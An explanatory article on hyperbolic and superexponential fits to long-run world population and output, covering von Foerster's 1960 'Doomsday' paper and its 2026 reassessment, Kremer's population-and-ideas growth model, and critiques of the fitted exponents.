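# Hyperbolic and superexponential fits to long-run world output and population

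## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does it reach infinity at a finite date?

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the thing growing, fast enough that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Estimates of world population and output over the last ten thousand years follow a curve of this kind fairly well until about the middle of the twentieth century. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to one to two thousand years of population figures and extrapolated it to infinity in November 2026. Other researchers have since fitted curves to much longer periods, some using estimates of output instead of population. Their curves usually reach infinity in the twenty-first century too. Hardly anyone who fits these curves expects an infinite population or economy, but researchers disagree about whether such a date provides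 any evidence about the coming decades.

The usual measure of output is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Compilers also adjust for living costs, since a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* starts in 1 CE and measures output in units of what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled a longer series at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It starts in 1 million BCE and uses 1990 dollars.

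A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year, and its doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. At a steady 1% a year, the doubling time is about 70 years; at 3.5%, it is about 20. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the rate keeps rising, growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

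World output has grown superexponentially. In Roodman's series, gross world product (GWP) took roughly 6,000 years to double from its level in 10,000 BCE, about 1,100 years from 1 CE, a little over 60 from 1820, and 19 from 2000. But growth did not accelerate steadily. GWP doubled in about 500 years between 1000 and 500 BCE, much faster than after 1 CE, and in only 15 years from 1950, faster than after 2000.

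### Why output once tracked population

For most of that span, most of the growth in output came from growth in population. On Roodman's figures, population rose about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while income per person rose by less than 80%. From 1820 to 2019, population rose about sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. Early incomes look flat partly by assumption, because Roodman set income in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. But the general picture, that most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, has a standard explanation that goes back to Thomas Malthus.

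Land is limited, so each extra worker on it adds less than the one before, and wages fall as population rises. Lower wages bring fewer births and more deaths, and population shrinks until wages recover. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of German population history, gives the usual equations:

w = α − βp  
b = c₁ + γw  
d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the wage, p the logarithm of population, b the birth rate and d the death rate. The level of technology is α, β measures how far a larger population depresses wages, γ and δ measure how births and deaths respond to wages, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Population settles where b = d, which gives w = (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ), so the long-run wage does not depend on technology. A better plough raises wages for a while, but the extra income supports more children, and population grows until the wage returns to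 its old level.

In such a Malthusian regime, income per person is nearly constant, so GWP is roughly proportional to population. Researchers can therefore use population estimates in place of output estimates for ancient times, and have been able to try the same equation on both.

### The growth equation

Write y for the size of the thing that grows (people, or dollars of GWP) and t for time in years. The equation behind most of the long-run fits is

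dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount y gains per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace, and the scale exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of y.

When B = 0, the growth rate is s regardless of size, so growth is exponential. When B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so a world with twice as many people has twice the percentage growth. For values in between, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

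If the world were split into two equal halves with no contact between them, the effect on growth would depend on B. Each half would still grow at the old rate if B were 0, but at half that rate if B were 1. A positive B therefore implies that people gain something from interacting with more people, as von Foerster and his colleagues saw in 1960.

The route to infinity becomes visible with a change of variable. Let x = y^(−B), which gets smaller as y gets larger. Differentiating gives dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, and putting the growth equation in for dy/dt cancels every y and leaves dx/dt = −s·B. So x loses the same amount every year. Anything that falls in a straight line hits zero at some date, t_c, and when x is zero y is infinite. Turning x back into y gives the solution:

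y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Here t_c − t is the number of years left. Mathematicians call t_c a finite-time singularity, and in a fitted model it is the explosion date. The number of years left equals 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate at time t. An economy that grows at 1% a year has 100 years left if B is 1 and 200 years if B is 0.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by a forecasting research group, gives about 200 years for the same 1%. In its data, a doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly gain by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, so B is between 0.5 and 0.75.

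Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a singularity occurs if the growth rate is proportional to any positive power B of size, not just B = 1. From a given growth rate, a smaller B only delays the singularity. Some writers use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1, while others use it for every B above 0. Roodman complained about this in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay that used both senses, because a reader could easily mistake evidence against B = 1 for evidence against any singularity. The wider sense is more useful, with "strictly hyperbolic" for B = 1.

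### Doublings that add up to a finite time

The same result follows without calculus. With B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the size doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a toy example in which the population is 100 million in 1 CE and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 250 and the fourth 125. There are infinitely many doublings, but 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on adds up to only 2,000 years.

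For any other B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, or about 0.68 times as long when B = 0.55. GWP doubled in 19 years, from $36.8 trillion in 2000 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. With B = 0.55, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, and the one after that 6. All the remaining doublings together would take 19 × 0.683/(1 − 0.683) years, or about 41, and would end near 2060.

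| Doublings after 2019 | GWP (1990 dollars) | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $147 trillion | 2038 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 2 | $295 trillion | 2057 | 2041 | 2033 |
| 3 | $589 trillion | 2076 | 2047 | 2036 |
| 4 | $1,178 trillion | 2095 | 2051 | 2037 |
| 10 | $75,000 trillion | 2209 | 2059 | 2038 |
| All | infinite | never | 2060 | 2038 |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses one observed doubling and one exponent, and assumes that the rule held throughout those 19 years and will continue to hold. The first assumption is wrong. On a curve with B = 0.55 that explodes in 2060, GWP would have been growing at about 4.4% a year by 2019, but in Roodman's series it grew by 2.9% that year. Starting the calculation from 2.9% moves the explosion to the early 2080s.

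A hyperbola's doubling time depends on the date from which it is measured. On the curve in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), the doubling time is 540 years from the year 1000 and 40 years from the year 2000. With B = 1, each doubling takes half the time left before the singularity, so either figure puts the singularity in 2080.

Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. In a double exponential, the logarithm of y grows exponentially, so the growth rate of y rises in proportion to the logarithm of y rather than to a power of y. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has solutions of this form, and Roodman contrasts them with the hyperbolic solution because they never reach a singularity. Their doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series that has no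 finite sum, unlike 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Over a limited stretch of noisy data, the two kinds of curve could be hard to tell apart.

The infinity also depends on treating growth as continuous, with every gain immediately feeding back into further growth. If growth comes in steps, say once a year, each step adds a finite amount to a finite amount, so y stays finite, though it soon becomes enormous. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the continuous formula diverges at a finite time, but the discrete version of the same model does not. Roodman suspects that the continuous approximation is good enough when the economy grows at 1% a year, but perhaps not when it grows at 1% an hour.

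### Drawing a hyperbola as a straight line

On ordinary axes GWP since 10,000 BCE looks like a hockey stick, and so would a great many other curves. A logarithmic vertical axis, which spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion equally, turns exponential growth into a straight line. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his paper, drew the best such line through his series, and it fits badly. To straighten a hyperbola, the horizontal axis has to be logarithmic too, and it has to count the years left before the explosion date. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

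log y = −(1/B)·log(t_c − t) + constant

which is a line of slope −1/B. It climbs from left to right because the years left are shrinking. Roodman drew this version with t_c = 2047, the median explosion date from his fitted model. The points lie close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to ripples on it. Followed forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Each tenfold cut in the years left multiplies GWP about 61 times, and there is always room for another cut.

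That closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyst must choose t_c before plotting the data. Johansen and Sornette fixed the date in advance because a fit that left it free was "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of date and exponent matched the data about equally well. They plotted world population against 2030, 2040 and 2050. A later date improved the fit to recent centuries and worsened the fit to early ones. The slopes, ignoring the sign, were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, corresponding to B values of about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. When they fitted the date as well, they got 2078 and a slope of 1.9, or a B near 0.5. The same population history therefore gave values of B from about 0.5 to 1.1, depending on the date.

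The horizontal scale also compresses the distant past. With 2047 as the end point, the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 take up as much width as the 900 years before them, and as much as the 9,000 years before those. A thousand-year standstill around 8000 BCE would shift a point sideways by only about 4% of that width, so an ancient departure from the trend has to be huge to be visible.

Strictly hyperbolic growth (B = 1) can be plotted without knowing the explosion date in advance. The inverse of population, 1/N, falls in a straight line against calendar time, and the explosion date is where the line meets zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends this graph, which physicists commonly use for phase transitions. He knew of no demographic paper that had drawn one, though Nielsen (2017) had already proposed a "method of reciprocal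 values" for the same purpose. On Yakovenko's graph, the line is nearly straight from 1800 to 2000 and, if extended, reaches zero in 2030. Before about 1700 the slope is about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 the data turn away from the line before it reaches zero. Both changes are hard to see on a log-log plot.

The inverse plot straightens only curves with B = 1. For GWP with B = 0.55, the analyst must plot GWP^(−0.55), which requires guessing the exponent instead of the date. The inverse plot also compresses recent values. 1/N is two thousand times as large for 4 million people as for 8 billion, so on a graph that goes back to 10,000 BCE, the last few centuries lie almost flat along the bottom.

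AI Impacts avoided both guesses by plotting doubling time against the logarithm of GWP, using calendar dates only to label points. If doubling time is also on a logarithmic scale, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with slope −B. The plot is noisy because each growth rate comes from the difference between two neighbouring estimates of size, and an error too small to notice in either estimate can double the apparent growth between them or erase it.

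## What did the 1960 doomsday paper predict, and what happened?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published the best-known hyperbolic fit to world population in *Science* on 4 November. The title of their paper, *Doomsday*, included the date Friday, 13 November 2026. According to the subtitle, population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

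World population did not become infinite on the date the paper predicted. It was about 8.3 billion, and its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. However, the formula had tracked population well for roughly thirty years after publication.

### A coalition against nature

The paper starts from ordinary population biology. If fertility and mortality per head are constant, the population grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between them. Biologists usually assume instead that the growth rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If the rate falls linearly, as a₀ − a₁N for a population of N, the population follows an S-shaped logistic curve and levels off at a₀/a₁. Logistic curves had fitted the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

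Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. Without communication, creatures compete with one another in something close to a zero-sum game with many players. Communication lets them form coalitions, and if the links become strong enough, the whole population acts as one player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may be more versatile, so extra people could make everyone safer and better off instead of hungrier. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) explains the idea by contrasting people with bacteria, which also multiply but cannot think of ways to overcome a shortage.

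So the authors made the growth rate rise with numbers:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the previous section's growth equation, with a₀ in place of the pace constant s and 1/k in place of the scale exponent B. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot called the assumption tentative and supported it with a few words about cities, mass communication and the "steady social build-up" of history. Economists later worked out a fuller theory of why more people might speed up growth. The 1960 fit could not test the coalition explanation, because any mechanism with the same exponent would produce the same curve.

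### The fit and its constants

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out figures that looked like copies of one another. A note at the end of the paper adds that their calculations ignored 1958. They then chose three constants by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of the squared errors, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

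where t is the calendar year. The stated errors were 5.5 years on the date, 0.14 × 10¹¹ on the number at the top and 0.009 on the exponent. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. With k = 0.99, B comes to 1.01, so the growth is strictly hyperbolic to within the error.

The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, and rounding allows any day from about the 12th to the 16th. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the authors chose the 13th as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Cohen also pointed out a margin of error of 5.5 years in the fine print of the paper's equations, which gives a range from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032.

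Two of the paper's other constants do not follow from its equations. A population's doubling time should be (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the years left before doomsday. For k = 0.99 the factor is 0.503, in line with the rule that each doubling takes half the remaining time, but the paper prints 0.445. This error shortens the calculated doubling time for 1960 from 34 years to 30. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) seems to repeat it, giving a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960.

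The other mistake is in a₀, which the authors give as 5.5 × 10⁻¹². They appear to have divided k by K, the formula's numerator (1.79 × 10¹¹), but their equations require k/K^(1/k), or about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². With the printed value, population would have been growing at 1.9% a year in 1960, compared with 1.5% on the fitted curve. Neither mistake affects the curve or the explosion date, because the authors calculated both constants after the fit.

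### What the authors meant seriously

Parts of the paper are plainly playful. The formula gives a population of one, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, and von Foerster and his co-authors remark that not even astronomers had proposed a universe that old. It also gives one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before the singularity, so the infinite population itself is not a practical concern. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which covered the paper when it came out, reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the date. He was using it to draw attention to the claim that any population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble.

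The paper's serious argument addressed a dispute over birth control. Optimists held that food technology would keep up with any number of people, while pessimists expected hunger and exhausted resources. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food. Population had stayed close to one smooth curve through several technological revolutions, and they took this to mean that people had always found the technology to feed themselves. They expected this principle of "adequate technology" to hold for at least three more generations. The problem would then be lack of space, and their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

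Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady much as a thermostat holds temperature. Keeping the population constant mattered more to them than its size. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the control had to act on births, which in 1960 meant roughly halving the birth rate, to an average of slightly more than two children per family. They listed proposals already in circulation, including heavy taxes on larger families, an end to tax deductions for children, and emigration into space without permission to return.

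They thought such a control would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and harder with every year of delay, but not impossible. This matters for judging the forecast, because a working peoplo-stat would have stopped population from following the formula.

### The letters, and the first checks

The paper drew a long argument in *Science*. In March 1961 the journal printed letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) and other correspondents, with a reply from von Foerster's team, under the heading *Doomsday*. The exchange ran to eleven pages, more than twice the length of the original article. The demographer Ansley Coale joined in that June, and von Foerster's team answered him too. The team's final contribution, in April 1962, was titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what follows if a stated rule continues, and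 "forecast" for what the writer expects to happen. By that usage the 1960 subtitle, with its "if", describes a projection.

Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the whole exchange, along with three cartoons about it by Walt Kelly, who drew the comic strip *Pogo*. Umpleby later treated the dispute between natural scientists and demographers as a scientific revolution in demography. The demographers worked from fertility and mortality. The natural scientists thought this left out people's ability to increase their resources by communicating.

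For a while the data supported the natural scientists. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* reported that there were more people than the formula predicted. An independent figure from those years was also above the formula's. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) wrote in September 1976 that the world was just passing 4 billion, while the formula gives 3.7 billion.

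### The formula against the counts

The formula was slightly low from 1960 to 1990. It gives 2.8 billion people at the start of 1960, when the real population was about 3 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when it was a little over 5 billion. By 2000 the formula was too high, giving 6.9 billion when the population was just over 6 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the real population of nearly 8 billion.

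The table shows the same thing in more detail by comparing the year population reached each billion with the year the formula reaches it. The first five milestones come from a list on the reference site FindEasy, which puts 4 billion two years earlier than Keyfitz did at the time. The last is the United Nations' date of 15 November 2022, as given in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The two right-hand columns compare average yearly growth since the previous billion with the formula's growth over the same years.

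| Population | Reached | Formula's date | Actual growth | Formula's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1964 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1989 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 2000 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2003 | 1.2% | 11% |

The growth columns diverge much earlier than the dates do. Population grew faster than the formula in the 1960s and early 1970s and built up a lead of about six years. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew more slowly than the formula, and its growth rate fell while the formula's rose. Umpleby correctly reported in 1987 that population was still ahead of schedule, but this was because of the earlier lead. The acceleration that produces a singularity had stopped more than a decade before.

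So most later writers put the break in the 1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population ahead of the model's prediction at the halfway point in 1994, though later data no longer supported the model. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993. Both were describing total population. A plot of growth rates would have shown the departure by the early 1980s, although it would have been hard then to tell a lasting change from a temporary dip.

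After 2000 the formula gives figures far above the actual population. On the day the United Nations counted 8 billion people, the formula gave 45 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts the total at 8.30 billion in July 2026, with growth of 0.83% for the year. The United Nations (2024) expected population to peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion, which the formula passes at about the start of 2009.

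### The verdicts of 2026

As the date approached, most commentators treated the paper as a failed prediction. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) called the estimate "dead wrong" but credited von Foerster with being right that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. MacEachern was kinder. He doubted that the paper's authors believed humanity would end, and thought the paper was still remembered because it gave a fixed date, since its mathematics would have lost most readers.

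*Science* itself ran a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, by Luis Rocha (2026), credits Birchenall with recovering what was new in the model and covering both its early successes and its eventual failure, but objects that Birchenall missed the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, recalls that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it was to assume a stationary world, and to press people to act on population growth before finite resources curbed it. Rocha also draws a larger lesson, that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so extrapolating from their past will fail.

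Rocha is surely right about what von Foerster believed, since *TIME* reported the same thing in 1960. The larger lesson is harder to find in the paper. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up because it always had, which is itself an extrapolation from the past. They also plotted other people's population projections on the same graph as their curve. So it seems fair to score the curve as a projection, even though nobody expected population to follow it through its last few years.

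Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, which has no term for it, but less true of the paper, which proposed cutting the birth rate by about half. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his coauthors had expected such a cut to require taxes and legislation, and did not foresee that so much of it would come from families' own decisions.

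### What the good fit was worth

Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their extrapolation by arguing that, with the data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that the task was even easier in 1960, because they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond the last observation.

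The 4% figure compares 69 calendar years of extrapolation with nearly two thousand years of data. On a logarithmic scale of the time left until doomsday, which straightens the curve, the extrapolation was far longer than the record. Between the year 0 and 1958, the time left shrank about 29-fold, from 2,027 years to 69, and population on the curve rose by nearly as much. Another 29-fold cut leads to 2024, with 2.4 years left and about 75 billion people on the curve, and infinitely many more such cuts follow before the predicted date.

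The stated error of 5.5 years assumes that the equation is true. It shows how far the date might move if the 24 estimates were scattered a little differently around the same kind of curve, but leaves out the chance that growth would stop following the curve. Even on its own terms the error looks too small, because Johansen and Sornette's free fit gives a date of 2078, which is more than nine times the stated error from the paper's date.

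Thirty years of accuracy was also a weaker success than it sounds. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960 and holding growth at 1.5% a year, the formula's rate for that year, gives 4.5 billion for 1987. The formula gives 4.7 billion, slightly closer to the true figure of 5 billion. By 1999 the two forecasts are about equally wrong, with the constant rate too low and the formula too high. For November 2022 the constant rate gives 7.6 billion, 5% below the count, while the formula gives more than five times the count. The constant rate's accuracy is partly luck, since real growth first rose above 1.5% and then fell below it. Still, for a generation after 1960 the counts gave little reason to prefer a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date over constant growth.

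## Why might growth speed up as the world gets larger?

The case for a hyperbola depends partly on whether there is a good reason for growth to speed up as the world gets larger. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky called the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to this pattern.

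The loop relies on ideas being nonrival, which means that, unlike with most goods, one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A million families can use the same crop rotation, for example. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries can benefit everyone, and Paul Romer made nonrivalry central to growth theory in 1990. An invention takes the same work to develop however many people use it. So twice as many people should find roughly twice as many ideas, and each idea is useful to twice as many people.

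### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this argument with the Malthusian regime. The model starts with output, Y, which depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

The exponent 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate, since sharecropping landlords usually took less than half the crop. Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1, which makes income per person Y/p = A·p^(α−1). For a given A, this falls as population rises.

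Next, Kremer holds income at ȳ, the level at which population neither grows nor shrinks. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ gives the population that the technology can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one-third, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

The remaining assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and each invention raises technology by a constant percentage. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two growth rates together gives

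growth rate of p = (g/(1−α))·p

This is the growth equation with B = 1, the same exponent von Foerster's team found by fitting a curve. If technology improved at a constant rate instead, population would only grow exponentially.

Populous countries have often not been the most inventive, which is an obvious objection to this explanation. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone whose inventions a country can use. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. Kremer also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent, in which case a country that is crowded and therefore poor might produce fewer ideas than a less crowded one. But in a Malthusian world income stays flat over the centuries, so total research still rises with population.

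Kremer also considered a more flexible research equation, which he took from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

Here ψ measures how research responds to the number of people. It is above 1 if people in larger populations stimulate one another, and below 1 if they mostly duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, φ, measures how existing technology affects further discovery. At φ = 1 each invention adds a constant percentage, as in the simple model. At φ = 0 it adds a constant amount, and below zero each advance makes the next one harder. Since income is fixed, A is proportional to p^(1−α), and substituting this into the research equation gives

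B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

With ψ = 1, φ = 0 and a land share of one-third, B is two-thirds. So a singularity arises more generally than strict proportionality, which is a special case.

### The same loop without a singularity

Ronald Lee's double-exponential model, published five years before Kremer's, describes a similar loop. Lee drew on the economist Ester Boserup, who held that crowding forces people to adopt better techniques. Kremer preferred to explain faster innovation by the larger number of inventors. If Boserup were right, he argued, people should have put less effort into innovating as their incomes rose, but incomes and innovation rose together over most of history.

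The more important difference is in the equations. Roodman writes Lee's model as a pair of equations in logarithms, in which the b's and c's are constants:

growth rate of p = b₁·ln p + b₂·ln A + c₁  
growth rate of A = b₃·ln p + b₄·ln A + c₂

A growth rate is the rate of change of a logarithm, so these are ordinary linear equations in ln p and ln A. Their solutions are sums of exponentials. Once the fastest-growing exponential dominates, ln p grows like e^(λt) for some constant λ, so population grows as a double exponential. Each doubling of population then adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simple model each doubling of population doubles the growth rate.

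The singularity therefore comes from how strongly growth responds to size, which the idea that more people produce more ideas doesn't determine on its own. In a crude check, Kremer's population figures fit his version, in which the growth rate is proportional to population, better than one in which each doubling of population adds the same amount to the growth rate. The figures put growth at 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people, and at 2.0% in the 1960s, with 3 billion. Equal increments per doubling would give growth of about 1.1% a year by 1 CE, while strict proportionality, scaled to the 1960s, would give 0.11%. The figure in the data is 0.056%, so proportionality is too high by a factor of two and equal increments by a factor of twenty. The ancient figures are very uncertain, but probably not by enough to make equal increments fit.

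### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested his model on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990, regressing the population growth rate in each period on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.03). The intercept was almost zero, as expected if the growth rate is proportional to population. Dropping everything before 200 BCE barely changed the slope, and the slope was also positive in three other historians' population series.

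He then estimated the exponent instead of assuming it was 1. The estimate depends on whether long periods get more weight than short ones and whether the sample includes the 1970s and 1980s, when growth was already slowing.

| Weighting | Last period begins | Estimate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length of period | 1980 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| By length of period | 1960 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
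| None | 1980 | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| None | 1960 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Roodman quotes 1.22, the estimate from the weighted regression that stops before the slowdown. Kremer advised caution about all four estimates, because a wide range of exponents fitted nearly as well. The spread between the estimates is several times their standard errors, so the 1.03 does not precisely confirm B = 1.

A more basic problem, which Ben Garfinkel points out in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, is that a regression of this kind gives a positive B for almost any history with one large, lasting rise in growth. If population had stood still until 1700 and then grown at 2% a year, B would come out well above zero, even though growth had not accelerated before or after 1700. When Garfinkel fitted the equation only to figures up to 1700, his range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value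 for exponential growth.

Kremer anticipated part of this. By his figures, world population grew by an average of less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to 1 CE, and by 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600, so growth sped up long before industrialization. But the largest increase coincides with the start of farming, and the later doubling of the growth rate depends on the population estimate for 1 CE.

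In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman defended the regression by pointing out that Kremer had checked whether his errors were independent. If growth had really jumped once, a smooth curve would miss in the same direction for long stretches, and the check should detect this. But Kremer's errors did come in runs, which weakens this defence. The usual measure, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated, and it was 1.10 and 0.84 in his two regressions on the full sample. Kremer suggested that a break around 200 BCE might be responsible.

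Even a perfect fit would not show why growth speeds up. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives the same B = 1 curve, without any role for ideas, from the number of possible pairs of people, N(N−1)/2, which grows roughly as N². This derivation explains human births poorly, since it implies that people have more children simply because there are more potential partners, but it fits the totals just as well.

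Kremer ruled out one rival explanation, in which technology speeds up by itself and population has no effect on it. To match the historical pattern, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have multiplied technology's growth rate by eight, but no such increase occurred.

### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test does not use the long time series. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

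By 1500 the regions' levels of technology ranked in the predicted order. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia came third, with a population that lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer reasoned that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

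He also used the model to predict population densities in 1500, after choosing research productivity to match the Old World exactly.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well, where it implies almost no growth in density over 11,500 years. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. It matches the Old World only if population growth responds to population more than six times as strongly as in the regression. Kremer attributed these errors to bad estimates for 10,000 BCE, differences in land quality and the slow spread of ideas within regions, among other things.

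This is better evidence for the link from people to ideas than the regression is, because a single worldwide jump in growth could not produce a ranking by size. But there are only five regions, and size brings other advantages, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The ranking also doesn't help determine the exponent, because any rule under which more people find more ideas would give the same ranking, including Lee's, which has no singularity.

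### Why constant growth is a special case

In the single growth equation, growth is constant only if B is exactly zero. Roodman shows that something similar holds in a much more complex model of the economy. His example has five inputs: technology, physical capital, population, human capital (people's skills) and natural resources. Natural resources are fixed, while each of the other inputs grows through reinvestment of a share of output and loses a fixed percentage a year to wear, death or forgetting.

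In Roodman's example, doubling technology doubles output, and also doubling people, capital and skills multiplies it by a further 1.87. The second factor is slightly less than two because resources have not grown. Output rises about 3.7-fold while the four inputs only double, which leaves more output to maintain and expand each unit of input. All four therefore grow faster, unless the advance in technology has made further progress much harder. An economy that is too small, however, cannot replace its losses, so it shrinks. Growth stays constant only if these two tendencies cancel exactly, which is why economists call constant growth a knife-edge case.

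Roodman's simulations show that a small difference in starting conditions can determine whether an economy takes off. He ran the model twice, with population starting at 1 and the other three inputs at either 0.03107 or 0.03117. The economy with the lower inputs sank into permanent poverty. The other barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800. Roodman had chosen its starting value to produce that date.

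Standard growth theory avoids accelerating growth by assumption. In the Solow–Swan model, the textbook account of growth since the 1950s, only capital depends on output. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the economist chooses. Capital by itself has diminishing returns, so it cannot keep growing faster than the other two combined, and output settles at a growth rate determined by theirs. If the number of workers rises by 1% a year and technology makes each worker 1.5% more productive each year, output ends up growing by about 2.5% a year.

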